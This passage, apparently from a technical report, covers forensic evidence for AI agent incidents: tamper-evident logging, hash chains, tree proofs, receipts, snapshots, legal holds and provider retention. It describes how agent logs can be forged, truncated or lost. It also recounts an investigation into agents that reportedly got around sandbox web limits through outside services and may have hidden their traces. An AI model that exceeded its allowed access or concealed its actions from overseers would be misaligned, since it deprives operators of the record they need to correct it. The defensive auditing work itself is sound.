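A log that the agent's own account can change is weak evidence, even if nobody has changed it. The harness or gateway should therefore send each entry at once to a log server on which the agent has no account. Ojewale and colleagues separate these roles in their design, with small programs that emit the events and an append-only store that keeps them.

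The credentials need the same separation. The program that sends entries should be able to add them but not read, change or delete them, and investigators should only be able to read. An agent that finds the sending credential in its container can add false entries, though it can't remove true ones, so it is safer to keep that credential with the gateway or another program outside the container. The person who administers the agent should not also administer the log server. A company with only one IT person could have an outside provider run the server.

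Append-only storage allows new entries but blocks changes to old ones. Its protection depends on who can switch it off. On Linux, an administrator can mark a file as append-only and can also remove the mark, so it stops an agent with an ordinary account but not one with administrator rights. Some cloud storage services offer a lock that even the customer's administrators can't lift before a set date. This lock suits metadata and hashes better than full content, which the company may have to erase on request.

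Schneier and Kelsey point out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that no cryptographic method can prevent the deletion of log entries. Preventing it requires a medium that can be written but not erased, such as a recordable disc or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

An entry is also open to tampering between the event and its arrival in safe storage. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, call the delay before an event is logged the "tamper window". If the gateway forwards its queue every five seconds, the entries for the deletion at 16:42:07 and the email at 16:42:11 could both still be on the laptop when the agent reports "Done". Schneier and Kelsey suggest matching the interval to the threat, so a machine that an attacker might take over once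 a minute should send its entries at least once or twice a minute.

For the riskiest calls, such as deletions, the gateway can close the window completely by holding the call until the log server confirms that it has the first entry. This adds one trip over the network to each such call. If a laptop is offline for hours, the window stays open that long, and protecting the record depends more on cryptography.

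### Hash chains

With the SHA-256 function, a hash is always 32 bytes long, and changing one character of the content gives a completely different value. A hash chain applies the function to each entry together with the hash of the entry before it:

`h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)`

Here e_i is the text of entry i, h_(i-1) is the previous entry's hash, || means joining the two end to end, and H is the hash function. The table applies this formula to the last three steps of the job. The hash after step 4 is 5c18…, and all values are invented.

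| Step | Entry | Original hash | Hash if someone changes "delete" to "read" in step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Read the fourth document | e90b… | e90b… |
| 6 | Delete the contract | 47d2… | b06e… |
| 7 | Send the email | 9a35… | 1fc8… |

If someone changes the word in step 6 but leaves the stored hashes alone, a reader who recomputes the chain gets b06e… for step 6, finds 47d2… in the log and knows that something is wrong at that point. Removing step 6 also causes a mismatch, because the hash of step 7 depends on 47d2….

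The chain doesn't protect against someone who also replaces the hashes. Computing them requires no secret, so anyone who can write to the log can change step 6, store the new hashes b06e… and 1fc8…, and leave a chain that passes every check. An ordinary computer can do this in a few seconds, even with a million entries. Removing entries from the end is even easier. Without step 7, the first six steps are still a valid chain, but they contain no record that the agent sent an email.

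The remedy is to give the latest hash to someone outside the company. Suppose the log server sends 9a35… and the number of entries to the company's external accountant at 16:43. Any log the company later produces for that moment must have seven entries for the job and end in 9a35…, which neither the edited nor the shortened version does. The accountant learns practically nothing about the documents from the 32-byte hash. She can also countersign the hash by adding the time and her digital signature and returning it. The company can then prove the date even if she keeps no archive.

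A hash protects only entries written before it was sent, and only from changes made after that. If one is sent each day, someone at the company has up to a day to rewrite an embarrassing entry. Sending one every hour or minute takes almost no extra work, provided the recipient is a program.

Organisations can also witness each other's logs. Schneier and Kelsey describe two machines that each write the other's latest hash into their own log, so that if one log were rewritten, it would contradict the other. *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement* (Maniatis and Baker, 2002) extends the idea to several services that don't trust one another.

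### Keys that change after every entry

A laptop that is offline can't send its latest hash to anyone. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method for this case that protects entries written before an attacker takes over the machine. The method uses a message authentication code (MAC), a tag that a program computes from content and a secret key. Nobody can produce a valid tag without the key.

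The conference version of their paper gives these steps:

1. The laptop and a trusted computer agree on a starting key, A_0.
2. For each entry j, the laptop extends the hash chain and uses the current key, A_j, to compute a tag on the chain's latest value.
3. It computes the next key by hashing the current one, `A_(j+1) = H("Increment Hash", A_j)`, and destroys A_j.
4. When the laptop next connects, the trusted computer derives every key from A_0 and checks the tags.

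An intruder who takes over the laptop after step 6 of the job finds only the key for step 7. Hashes can't be run backwards, so he can't recover the key for step 6 or make a valid tag for an earlier entry he has changed. An entry already written is unprotected only if he arrives in the short time before the laptop destroys its key. Once he has taken over, he also has every later key, so he can write whatever he likes from then on.

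An intruder can still delete entries. To make this noticeable, the laptop ends each log with a closing entry and then destroys the last key. If he cuts the log short, he can't add a closing entry at the earlier point because he lacks the key for it. But a log without a closing entry may still be in use, so an agent that runs for months should close its log every day and start another. The opening exchange with the trusted computer also prevents anyone from claiming that no log ever existed.

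Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt each entry with a separate key derived from A_j and the type of entry. The trusted computer can give a reader the encryption key for one entry, so she can read that entry but not alter it. The company could use this to show a staff representative the employee's instruction but not the customer's documents.

Whoever keeps A_0 can compute every later key and forge the whole log. If the company keeps it, the company can use the tags to check that no intruder changed anything, but a customer who suspects the company has little reason to trust them. Digital signatures avoid part of this problem, because a reader can check a signature without being able to make one. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) quotes a message in which Kelsey credits Jason Holt with a version that uses signatures and calls it far more practical.

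### Tree logs and their proofs

Checking one entry in a hash chain is cumbersome because the reader needs the hash of every later entry to connect it to the latest hash. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, arrange the hashes in a tree instead. They also assume that nobody trusts the organisation keeping the log, so it must be able to prove its honesty whenever an auditor asks.

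For the seven entries of the job, a slightly simplified tree looks like this.

| Hash | Computed from | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d, e, f, g | One entry each | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| p | a and b | 1 and 2 |
| q | c and d | 3 and 4 |
| r | e and f | 5 and 6 |
| s | p and q | 1 to 4 |
| t | r and g | 5 to 7 |
| Head | s and t | 1 to 7 |

The log server signs and publishes only the head. To prove that the deletion in step 6 is in the log, it sends the entry along with the hashes e, g and s. The reader hashes the entry to get f, combines e and f into r, then r and g into t, and finally s and t. If the result equals the published head, the log contains exactly that entry at that place. This proof of inclusion doesn't require her to see any other entry.

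Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A hash tree with 1,048,576 (2^20) entries has 20 levels, so the proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A proof from a hash chain of the same length would take about half a million hashes on average, or about 16 MB. In a test with 80 million entries, Crosby and Wallach's prototype returned a proof of about 3 KB, where a chain would have needed 800 MB.

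A proof of consistency shows that the log server has only added entries since an earlier head. Suppose an auditor saved the head after step 4, s. After step 7, the server sends her t, the hash of steps 5 to 7, and she checks that hashing s and t together gives the new head. If the server had changed step 3, the first half of the tree would have a different hash, and no value of t would produce the new head. For other log lengths the proof takes a few more hashes, but Crosby and Wallach show that it never needs more than two per level, which is 40 hashes or 1,280 bytes for a million entries.

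These proofs protect a log only if somebody asks for them. A dishonest company could also keep two versions of the log, showing its accountant the one with the deletion and the customer the one without it. Each version would pass every check on its own. The accountant and the customer would notice only if they compared heads, or if the company had to publish all its heads in one place. Auditors can check a sample of the heads, as long as every head has some chance of being checked.

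Crosby and Wallach also describe an extension of the tree in which the program that submits an entry can flag it as important. The tree carries the flag upwards along with the hashes. If the company flagged deletions and outgoing messages, an investigator could request all flagged entries and get proof that the list includes every flagged entry in the log. The server can also delete old unflagged entries and prove that it deleted no others.

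Operators can use existing software for this. Trillian, which transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains, keeps its log in the same kind of tree.

### What the protection costs

A recorder of operating-system events may have to compute tags for thousands of events a second, and it loses some if its method is too slow. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues built a recorder called Nitro to avoid these losses. It runs in the kernel through eBPF and tags each event immediately, before an attacker can gain control. Like Schneier and Kelsey's method, it overwrites the key after every entry.

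Nitro also prevents a truncation attack that works on KennyLoggings, an earlier system. KennyLoggings stores its tags unencrypted next to the entries, so an attacker can delete the latest entries and put back an old tag, and the shortened log then passes the check. Nitro prevents this by encrypting its stored tags.

The table gives the share of log data that four recorders lost in the group's heaviest stress tests.

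| Recorder | Tamper-evident | Mail server | Compiling the Linux kernel | Worst of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 93.9% | 30.9% | 98.0% |
| eAudit with tags added | Yes | 35.7% | 9.8% | 52.1% |
| eAudit | No | 1.9% | 0% | 4.9% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0.4% | 0% | 2.2% |

eAudit lost nothing in the two comparisons described earlier, so the small losses here suggest that its record depends on the load. Adding tags to it without redesigning the rest increased its losses about 35-fold. Zhao and colleagues report that Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems under stress and 2 to 10 times better with everyday programs. Most of that advantage is over QuickLog2, since Nitro's running costs were about the same as eAudit's or lower. They ran these tests on virtual machines with 36 processor cores, so the figures may differ on an employee's laptop.

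Nitro keeps tagged events in memory and moves them on at intervals of 200 milliseconds and one second. An attacker can't change them unnoticed in that time, but a power cut would destroy them. Nitro also can't stop someone from wiping the disk, so its entries have to be sent to another machine as well.

Logs of tool calls are small enough that the speed of protecting them hardly matters. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes creating one hash-chained record each time an agent passes on information, such as when it delegates work. If each record takes 512 bytes, an illustrative size that excludes the text of documents and messages, a run with a thousand records produces about half a megabyte.

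### Unaltered is not the same as true

All these methods protect an entry only after a program has written it. If a faulty harness logs "read" when it has run a delete command, the chain preserves the incorrect entry. If the agent deletes the contract from inside a script and the harness logs only the script, there is no entry for the deletion to protect, and the chain still passes every check.

The inventors of these methods acknowledge that the methods don't guarantee truthful entries. Crosby and Wallach note that a malicious program submitting entries "could insert garbage". In the message quoted above, Kelsey warns that cryptographic logs work only if the logging machine is honest when it writes them. Metere, whose gateway keeps a hash-chained log, also assumes that the machine running it can be trusted.

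Financial auditors have long tested separately for occurrence (whether the recorded events happened) and completeness (whether all the events were recorded). *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies this distinction to agents. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also treats the integrity of the evidence and the ability to recover what the agent did as separate dimensions.

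Zhao illustrates the difference with an invented firm that claims a person approves every email its agent sends outside. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained. It includes a confirmation for one email to a press address, entered in the agent's chat window under an employee's account. The mail gateway's log shows that the email was sent. But the firm's policy requires approval from its authorisation server, and that server's log, which is complete for the period, has no approval for this email, so the firm's claim is false. A reader with only the agent's log could have verified every signature and still mistaken the confirmation for a proper approval.

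To test the broader claim "our logs are complete and tamper-proof", Zhao would have an auditor check the signatures and the chain against keys and an earlier hash held by another party, then compare the log with a record that the agent doesn't write. Even if both checks succeed, the auditor can't rule out actions that no second record covers or conclude that the log is tamper-proof.

### Signed receipts and blockchains

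Several recent proposals give every tool call a signed receipt. Who signs the receipt mostly determines whether it is evidence that the entry is true.

In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the program that runs the tool calls signs a receipt for each one with a key that the model can't read. If the model claims to have searched a mailbox but didn't, no valid receipt exists, and a program can catch the false claim immediately. However, the operator controls the signing program and could make it sign anything. In the paper's example receipt, the signature covers the tool's name, the time and the hashes of the input and output, but not the separate field for the number of results. Someone could change that number from 3 to 0 without invalidating the signature, and a reader would need the original output to notice.

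In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) moves the signing key to the service that the agent calls. Under this protocol, named Sello, the mail provider would sign a receipt for the office agent's email, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public tree log. The owner could then find the receipt without relying on the agent or its operator. The receipt contains the outcome, the time, and hashes of the request and reply. In most of the earlier schemes Figuera compares, the agent, its platform or a gateway on the operator's side holds the key.

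A receipt from the mail provider is better evidence that the agent called its service than anything the harness could sign. But Figuera notes that an agent that calls no service leaves no receipt, a service can collude with the operator, and services currently have no reason to issue receipts. The contract's deletion would also have no receipt unless the company changed its setup, because receipts depend on an access token that identifies the agent's owner, and the synchronisation program reaches the cloud storage through the employee's ordinary login.

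A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so that no single party can rewrite it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses one to anchor agents' audit trails. It presents hash chains, tree logs and blockchains as suited to different assumptions about whom the reader trusts. Anchoring a log means storing its latest hash on the blockchain, which serves the same purpose as sending the hash to the accountant. This is worthwhile if the parties can't agree on a witness, but a small company with a willing accountant gains little from it.

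The table shows how the proposals handle four faults. It assumes the company has changed its setup so that the agent calls the cloud storage with its own token and the storage provider issues receipts.

| Fault | Would anchoring on a blockchain reveal it? | Would receipts signed by the harness? | Would receipts signed by the storage provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits the deletion entry a week later | Yes | Yes, unless that person has the key | Yes, by comparison |
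| The harness logs "read" when it ran "delete" | No | No | Yes, by comparison |
| A script deletes the contract, but the harness logs only the script | No | No | Yes, if the script used the agent's token |
| The agent deletes a file that was only in the container, and the harness logs nothing | No | No | No |

The claim that signed receipts or blockchains make an agent's log trustworthy therefore holds for the first fault. For the next two, the investigator needs a record from a system that took part in the event, and the signature only helps her confirm where that record came from. Even a genuine receipt may not support the conclusion someone draws from it, so *Actions with Receipts* (2026) reports whether a receipt is intact separately from whether the evidence supports the agent's claim. For the file that was only in the container, no outside service has a record to sign, so the investigator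 would have to rely on operating-system events from inside it, if something forwarded them before the reset.

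## Preserving deleted content and reset state

Even if forwarded in time, those events show only the name of the file the agent removed, not its contents. An investigator can therefore have a complete, unaltered list of the agent's actions and still be unable to recover the text of the document they need.

### How content disappears

Overwriting a file loses its previous content just as deletion does, but the loss is harder to notice because the file still exists. If the agent had changed the price in the contract and saved it under the same name, anyone who opened it later would see a normal contract with the wrong price.

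Operators often create a container for a single task and destroy it when the task ends, along with the agent's scripts, downloads and unfinished files. Resetting a container discards what the agent created and restores what it deleted, so the container may look as if the agent had done nothing. *CUSTOS* (2026), a design for preserving evidence in cloud systems, warns that security software's automatic response to an alert can also destroy the temporary state of a short-lived container before anyone has examined it.

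Long conversations lose content when the harness replaces them with a summary, a step known as compaction. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that nobody can detect errors in the summary by reading it alone. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found in its tests that about one of three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two of the three after the tenth. Suppose the employee had started a long job with the rule "never delete anything signed", and the summary left it out. An investigator would need the original conversation to see that she gave the rule, and the summary to see that the agent no longer had it when it deleted the contract.

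Copies also disappear when a retention period ends or when an outside company deletes its own without warning. The operator may not learn of the deletion until it asks for the copy.

According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), established forensic standards already address evidence that disappears quickly, but they don't cover in detail prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls or the changing state of a deployed system. An incident team following an ordinary checklist might copy the laptop's disk but miss the agent's cloud container.

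### A file that existed for seven minutes

Suppose the office agent is preparing a price quote in its container. At 10:00 it creates quote.txt with a command that contains the file's whole text, including twelve prices. At 10:05 it runs a short script that looks up the company's current discount rates and lowers the prices. At 10:07 it deletes the file, and at 10:15 the operator resets the container to its 9:55 state. The next day, a manager wants to know what prices were in the file when the agent deleted it.

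The table assumes that all the logs are outside the container and that the versioned store, which keeps earlier versions of each file, receives every change immediately.

| Source | 10:00, creation | 10:05, edit | 10:07, deletion | 10:15, reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final state of the container | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Files as they were at 9:55 |
| Transcript | The command and the full first version | The script and its output, "12 prices updated" | The delete command | Nothing, if the job had ended |
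| Device log | A program created the file | The script ran and wrote to the file | A program removed the file | The container stopped and restarted |
| Model gateway's log | Same as the transcript | Same as the transcript | The delete command | Nothing |
| Tool gateway's log | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Versioned store | The first version | The second version | A deletion mark; both versions remain | Nothing |

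Only the versioned store has the discounted prices. The manager could use the transcript to have someone rerun the script on the first version, but the result would be right only if the discount rates hadn't changed since 10:05. The device log shows only that the script wrote to the file, which rules out a silent failure.

If the transcript and the device log had been inside the container, the reset would also have returned them to their 9:55 state, before the file existed. Anyone who inspected the container at 10:20 would have found no file, no log entry about a file and no gap in the log, just as if the agent had never written a quote.

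### Copies, versions and snapshots

The simplest countermeasure is for the harness to copy a file to storage outside the container before it runs a plain delete command. A copy made at 10:07 would have saved the discounted prices. OpenClaw does something similar with its own transcripts, renaming a deleted session instead of erasing it. An agent that deleted 100 files the size of the contract every day would add about 41 MB of copies a day. A large database could take many minutes to copy, so the operator needs to set a size limit and log each file that exceeds it.

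Copying before deletion doesn't help with overwriting or with deletions inside a script. The company also ends up keeping documents that someone may have had a good reason to delete, perhaps because a customer asked. The copies therefore need their own expiry date and access list.

Versioned storage also covers overwriting and scripts, because the storage service saves the earlier version whichever program makes the change. It uses more space. If an agent saves the 412 KB contract 200 times and the service keeps a full copy each time, the versions take up about 82 MB. The agent's credential must not allow it to erase old versions. The operator should also find out how many versions the service keeps and for how long. If the service keeps versions of deleted files for more than six weeks, the company can still recover the contract when the customer asks.

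Timing also matters, because a synchronisation program that uploads changes every ten minutes would never have uploaded the quote if it had run at, say, 9:58 and 10:08.

A snapshot is a copy of the container's state at one moment. Taking one before every reset preserves scripts, downloads and local logs that nobody thought to copy separately. A snapshot that includes memory also preserves running programs and any passwords they were using, so it needs the same protection as those passwords. But a snapshot taken just before the 10:15 reset would not contain the quote, because the agent deleted it at 10:07. The operator would have needed to take one between 10:05 and 10:07.

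Frequent snapshots slow the agent down. *DeltaBox* (2026) measured two existing systems for running agents in isolated virtual machines. The agent had to wait 840 milliseconds for each snapshot in CubeSandbox and 1,072 milliseconds in E2B. At 500 tool calls a day, a snapshot after each call would add seven to nine minutes. Saving and managing the virtual machine's state took most of the time (the memory snapshot alone took 84% in CubeSandbox), while the file system took at most 11%. An operator who only needs the files can therefore avoid much of the delay by leaving out memory.

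To reduce the delay, *Planarian* (2026) instead takes snapshots between tool calls, when no tool is changing the files, and can do so while the model is working on its next reply. The harness, the user or the agent can request a snapshot after every call or less often. For evidence, it is better to have the harness decide when to take snapshots, because the agent could otherwise control what they miss.

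Full copies use a lot of storage. If a container holds 2 GB and the operator resets it 20 times a day, saving a full copy at each reset takes up 1.2 TB over 30 days. Incremental snapshots, which store only what has changed, would normally need far less, since a single step by the agent changes only a small part of the container.

Snapshots can also conflict with the need to stop an agent quickly. If the office agent starts deleting customers' folders, it can delete more while its state is being saved. In *CUSTOS*, when the policy requires evidence, the system delays isolating the container until it has captured the state or a time limit runs out. If an agent acts through a gateway, the operator can reduce this conflict by blocking its outgoing calls before taking the snapshot.

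Sending logs out of the container as the agent works would have preserved everything in the table except the container's own state and the file versions. For tool calls, this takes little storage, as the earlier figures show. The harness should also send the full conversation before each compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* tested saving the earlier conversation in a file for the agent to use, but this did not consistently improve on an ordinary summary. The saved conversation would therefore be for investigators, and operators shouldn't expect it to improve the agent's work.

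### Holding automatic deletion

Once someone suspects an incident, the operator should suspend automatic deletion of anything that might be relevant. Lawyers call this a legal hold when a court case requires it. Unlike the other measures, it doesn't need to be in place before an incident, but it can only save what still exists.

In the contract example, the customer asks for the contract on 16 November, six weeks after the job. A hold that day would save the harness's full content, which would otherwise expire on 3 January, and stop the IT department from wiping the laptop. The cloud provider's log can still be exported. The AI provider's 30-day copy expired around 4 November, so the hold would be too late to save it.

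Preserving records depends mostly on knowing which deletions to stop, so someone needs a list of every system that deletes records automatically and the person who can suspend each one. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for keeping evidence about multi-agent systems, would have the deployer sign and publish a document before the system starts work. The document lists which channels the deployer records, which known channels it doesn't, and how long it will keep the evidence. An investigator who finds no transcript can then tell whether the deployer never planned to keep one or promised one and needs to explain why it is missing.

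A hold also keeps data that people expected to be deleted. The company can limit this by restricting the hold to a named agent, job and period, and by moving the relevant records to separate storage so that ordinary deletion can continue elsewhere.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

A New York case shows what happens when a hold is much broader. The New York Times and other plaintiffs sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's outputs as evidence. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything. She asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the conversations of users who had requested deletion. OpenAI objected that users had asked for these deletions and that many privacy laws provided for them.

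In *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI on 13 May to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. She did so partly because OpenAI had still not said whether it would preserve the data without an order, and partly because the volume of deleted conversations appeared significant from the plaintiffs' figures. The order came nearly four months after the January hearing and couldn't restore what OpenAI had deleted in between.

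OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) called the newspaper's demand an overreach that conflicted with the company's promise to remove deleted chats within 30 days. The order affected users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and customers who used OpenAI's programming interface (API) on standard terms. It didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or API customers with zero-retention terms, whose conversations OpenAI didn't store. OpenAI kept the data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

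The objection has some merit, because most of these users had nothing to do with the lawsuit. But the court could always narrow the hold later, while no ruling could recover a conversation once OpenAI had deleted it. A few days later, Wang declined to reconsider the order, saying it was too early to judge whether the burden was proportionate.

*New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan) reports that the dispute over new data ended in a compromise, which the court approved on 9 October 2025. The agreement ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve data as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and to keep preserving data for certain listed accounts. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for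 OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), Wang ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to hand over 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text. She left the plaintiffs' request for sanctions undecided.

Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion by user, region or product. Such a system would have made OpenAI's position easier. A company with one office agent can do this with a setting for each agent or customer.

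### Provider retention periods

If an operator has no transcripts of its own, the AI provider may still have a copy. On standard terms, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to detect abuse, or longer if the law or a safety concern requires it. OpenAI makes these logs to enforce its own policies, so customers shouldn't count on getting access to them.

Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that prompts and replies are not retained by default, except for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, which require 30 days of retention. A June 2026 copy of Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* instead says that data is automatically deleted within 30 days. Under either wording, an investigator shouldn't expect Anthropic to still have an ordinary API exchange after a month.

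The table gives the terms for each company's API in November 2026.

| Data | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts and replies | Up to 30 days in abuse logs; the Responses API also stores them for at least 30 days by default | None by default, or up to 30 days, depending on the page; 30 days for the most capable models |
| Conversations and agent sessions that the provider stores as a service | Until the customer deletes them | Until the customer deletes them |
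| Files in the provider's own containers | Until the container expires or the customer deletes it | Up to 30 days |
| Content that safety systems flag | Longer if reasonably necessary to prevent harm | Up to two years |
| Data sent to another company's tools | That company's rules | That company's rules |

Zero-retention terms apply only to certain features. If a customer with such terms uses Anthropic's code execution tool, Anthropic may still keep the container's data for up to 30 days. An investigator should find out which features the agent used before concluding that the provider has no data. The terms can also affect compaction. When OpenAI's servers summarise a long conversation and the customer has turned storage off, OpenAI keeps no data from that step, so the harness has to save the original conversation.

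In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic took different positions on retaining data from their most capable models. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system meant to detect risks that appear only across several interactions, while keeping zero retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's requirement that data be retained for 30 days. With zero retention, the provider has no second copy that an investigator could use to check a suspect log.

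Thirty days is short compared with the time incidents take to become public. Manifold Security, a vendor, counted 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators hadn't intended. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* The operators may have found out sooner and saved their records. But if the records were kept for only 30 days, a customer who first learned of a typical incident from the disclosure would have found that the record of the first action had been deleted 40 days earlier.

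### Logs that companies choose not to keep

Companies also discard records to save money. In a 2026 survey of 450 senior IT leaders, half of the organisations dropped or never collected an average of 86% of their logs, according to Help Net Security's *Companies are discarding the logs they need to catch a breach*. These enterprises spent an average of close to $2.5 million a year on logging tools. The people who decide what to drop usually work in engineering or cost control and may never speak to those who investigate incidents.

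Dynatrace, which sells log-management software, commissioned the survey. The research firm Coleman Parkes carried it out in January and February among companies with annual revenues of at least $750 million. Dynatrace benefits if companies think their current logging is inadequate, so the figure deserves some caution. The 86% is an average for only the half of the companies that exclude logs, and it covers all kinds of logs, many of them repetitive, so it doesn't mean that an investigator would be missing 86% of an agent's actions.

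The survey still shows that an operator can't assume its company keeps everything the agent's software produces. A general cut in logging can easily include agent logs, because tool calls look repetitive. A cost-saving rule that keeps a random fifth of the entries has an 80% chance of dropping the one for the contract. Exempting the log of tool calls from such rules costs very little.

### Missing records in the Asymmetric Security investigation

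Outside services kept, lost or hid much of the evidence in an investigation that the digital forensics company Asymmetric Security published on 1 October 2026. For *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours using only public data to trace what OpenAI's agents had done on the web between March and September. The agents appeared to be researching health statistics and other data, possibly for an evaluation. Their sandbox restricted web access, so they had public web services open pages for them.

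*OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company's initial findings listed 55 websites, including those of US government agencies, and that most of the data the agents collected was public. Majid and colleagues could not rule out access to sensitive data, because some of the agents' methods had left records "erased or inaccessible". Three services show how this happened.

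| Service | What happened to the record | What could still fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| urlquery, which opens links and publishes a report | From 14 June, agents created private accounts, which limited what outsiders could see | The company's own records, if it kept them |
| ntfy, which delivers short notifications | Messages expire after 12 hours by default | The agents' transcripts, if they include the messages |
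| A public wiki | An administrator deleted a page on which an agent had asked for Australian prescription data | A copy on another website, which the investigators found |

The details about urlquery and ntfy come from The Indian Express' *How OpenAI’s runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites* (2026). There was evidence that agents had used ntfy to retrieve data, but no way to tell what the data was. Activity aimed at Australian organisations peaked between 16 and 21 June. OpenAI learned of the Australian incident in mid-August, when any notifications from June had been gone for about eight weeks.

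The Indian Express's headline presents the missing records as deliberate concealment, and Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites* states that the agents deleted access logs or made them inaccessible. Majid and colleagues' wording is more cautious. Pippa Thompson, co-founder of Asymmetric Security, told the Financial Times it was possible that the agents were deliberately covering their tracks. Her company could not establish whether they were, or whether a test's restrictions had led them to these tools.

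The evidence fits both explanations. An agent that chose ntfy only because it could deliver data would leave the same gap after 12 hours as one that wanted to hide the data. The private accounts are more suspicious, but an account at a scanning service can also unlock extra features, which would have helped an agent with few ways to reach the web. An administrator, not an agent, deleted the wiki page.

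OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was reviewing the activity and that most of it involved "routine research tasks". When Smalley's article appeared, no outside expert had confirmed the findings. Investigators would need the agents' reasoning, transcripts and tool calls to settle the question of intent, and logs from the websites and services the agents used to establish what data they obtained. OpenAI would be the obvious source for the transcripts, if it kept them, but some of the activity in the attack on Hugging Face was missing from the transcripts.

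## Estimating what is missing and reconstructing an incident

An investigator can often show that log entries are missing and sometimes estimate how many. She can look for gaps in sequence numbers, check whether harmless test actions appear in the log, compare one record with another, or estimate the total number of actions from the overlap between two records. The first two work best if the operator prepared for them before the incident, while the other two need only a second record.

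### Gaps and test actions

If a program numbers its log entries, an investigator can detect some losses. For example, a gateway log that runs from entry 5001 to entry 5521 should contain 521 entries, so if the investigator counts 515, six are missing. The program that first writes an entry should number it. If the central store assigns numbers on arrival instead, an entry lost on the way never gets a number and leaves no gap in the sequence.

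Gaps can also appear when no entries have been lost. An extract that covers only the office agent will skip entries 5519 and 5520, which belong to other agents, so the investigator has to run the test on the full log. If the counter restarts at 1 after a crash, any entries lost at the end of the previous run leave no gap. Numbering also cannot reveal an action that never reached the program, such as the deletion of the contract, which bypassed the tool gateway.

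Test actions can catch that kind of loss. The operator has the agent do harmless things with recognisable names, then looks for each one in the log. The checks on Copilot and Cowork described earlier used one or two such actions, which is enough to find a complete failure but not to measure a partial loss. If the agent carries out 30 test actions and all 30 appear, the log could still be losing nearly 10% of actions, because a log with that loss rate would still record all 30 about one time in twenty. Ruling out a loss rate above 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 test actions, all of which must appear.

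The tests should resemble the agent's real work. For the office agent, they would include a deletion by a plain command, a deletion inside a script, a call that the gateway refuses, an email, and a few actions while the laptop is busy, when recorders are most likely to lose events. A test in November is weak evidence about the October log, because the settings may have been different then. Running one test action every day solves this, because a missing entry means that logging probably failed that day. The operator should keep a list of the tests so that later readers don't mistake them for real work.

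### Matching two records

To match two records, an investigator looks for each action listed in one record in the other. If the cloud storage's log lists a deletion that the transcript lacks, the agent may have deleted the file from inside a script, the employee may have deleted it herself, or part of the transcript may be missing. The investigator has to find out which of these happened before counting the entry as lost from the transcript.

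Checking each entry in the cloud storage's log against the transcript can show which actions are missing from the transcript, but not which are missing from the log. A full comparison also has to check each action in the transcript against the log.

With thousands of entries, a sample is enough if a program picks it at random. People tend to choose striking events, which usually leave more traces than ordinary ones, so a hand-picked sample will make the record look more complete than it is.

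### The overlap estimate

Suppose the harness's log contains 80 actions from one job, the laptop's event log contains 60, and 48 actions are in both. The harness recorded 48 of the 60 actions in the laptop's log, or 80%. If it recorded the same share of all the actions, its 80 entries are 80% of the total, and the total is 100:

`N = n_1 × n_2 / m = 80 × 60 / 48 = 100`

Here n_1 and n_2 are the numbers of actions in the two logs, m is the number in both, and N is the estimated total. Together, the logs contain 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different actions, so about eight are in neither.

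| | In the laptop's log | Not in the laptop's log | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the harness's log | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Not in the harness's log | 12 | About 8 | About 20 |
| Total | 60 | About 40 | About 100 |

Ecologists use the same calculation, known as capture–recapture, to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the true total between 92 and about 108. Matching errors also affect the estimate, which rises to 109 if the investigator overlooks four of the 48 matches.

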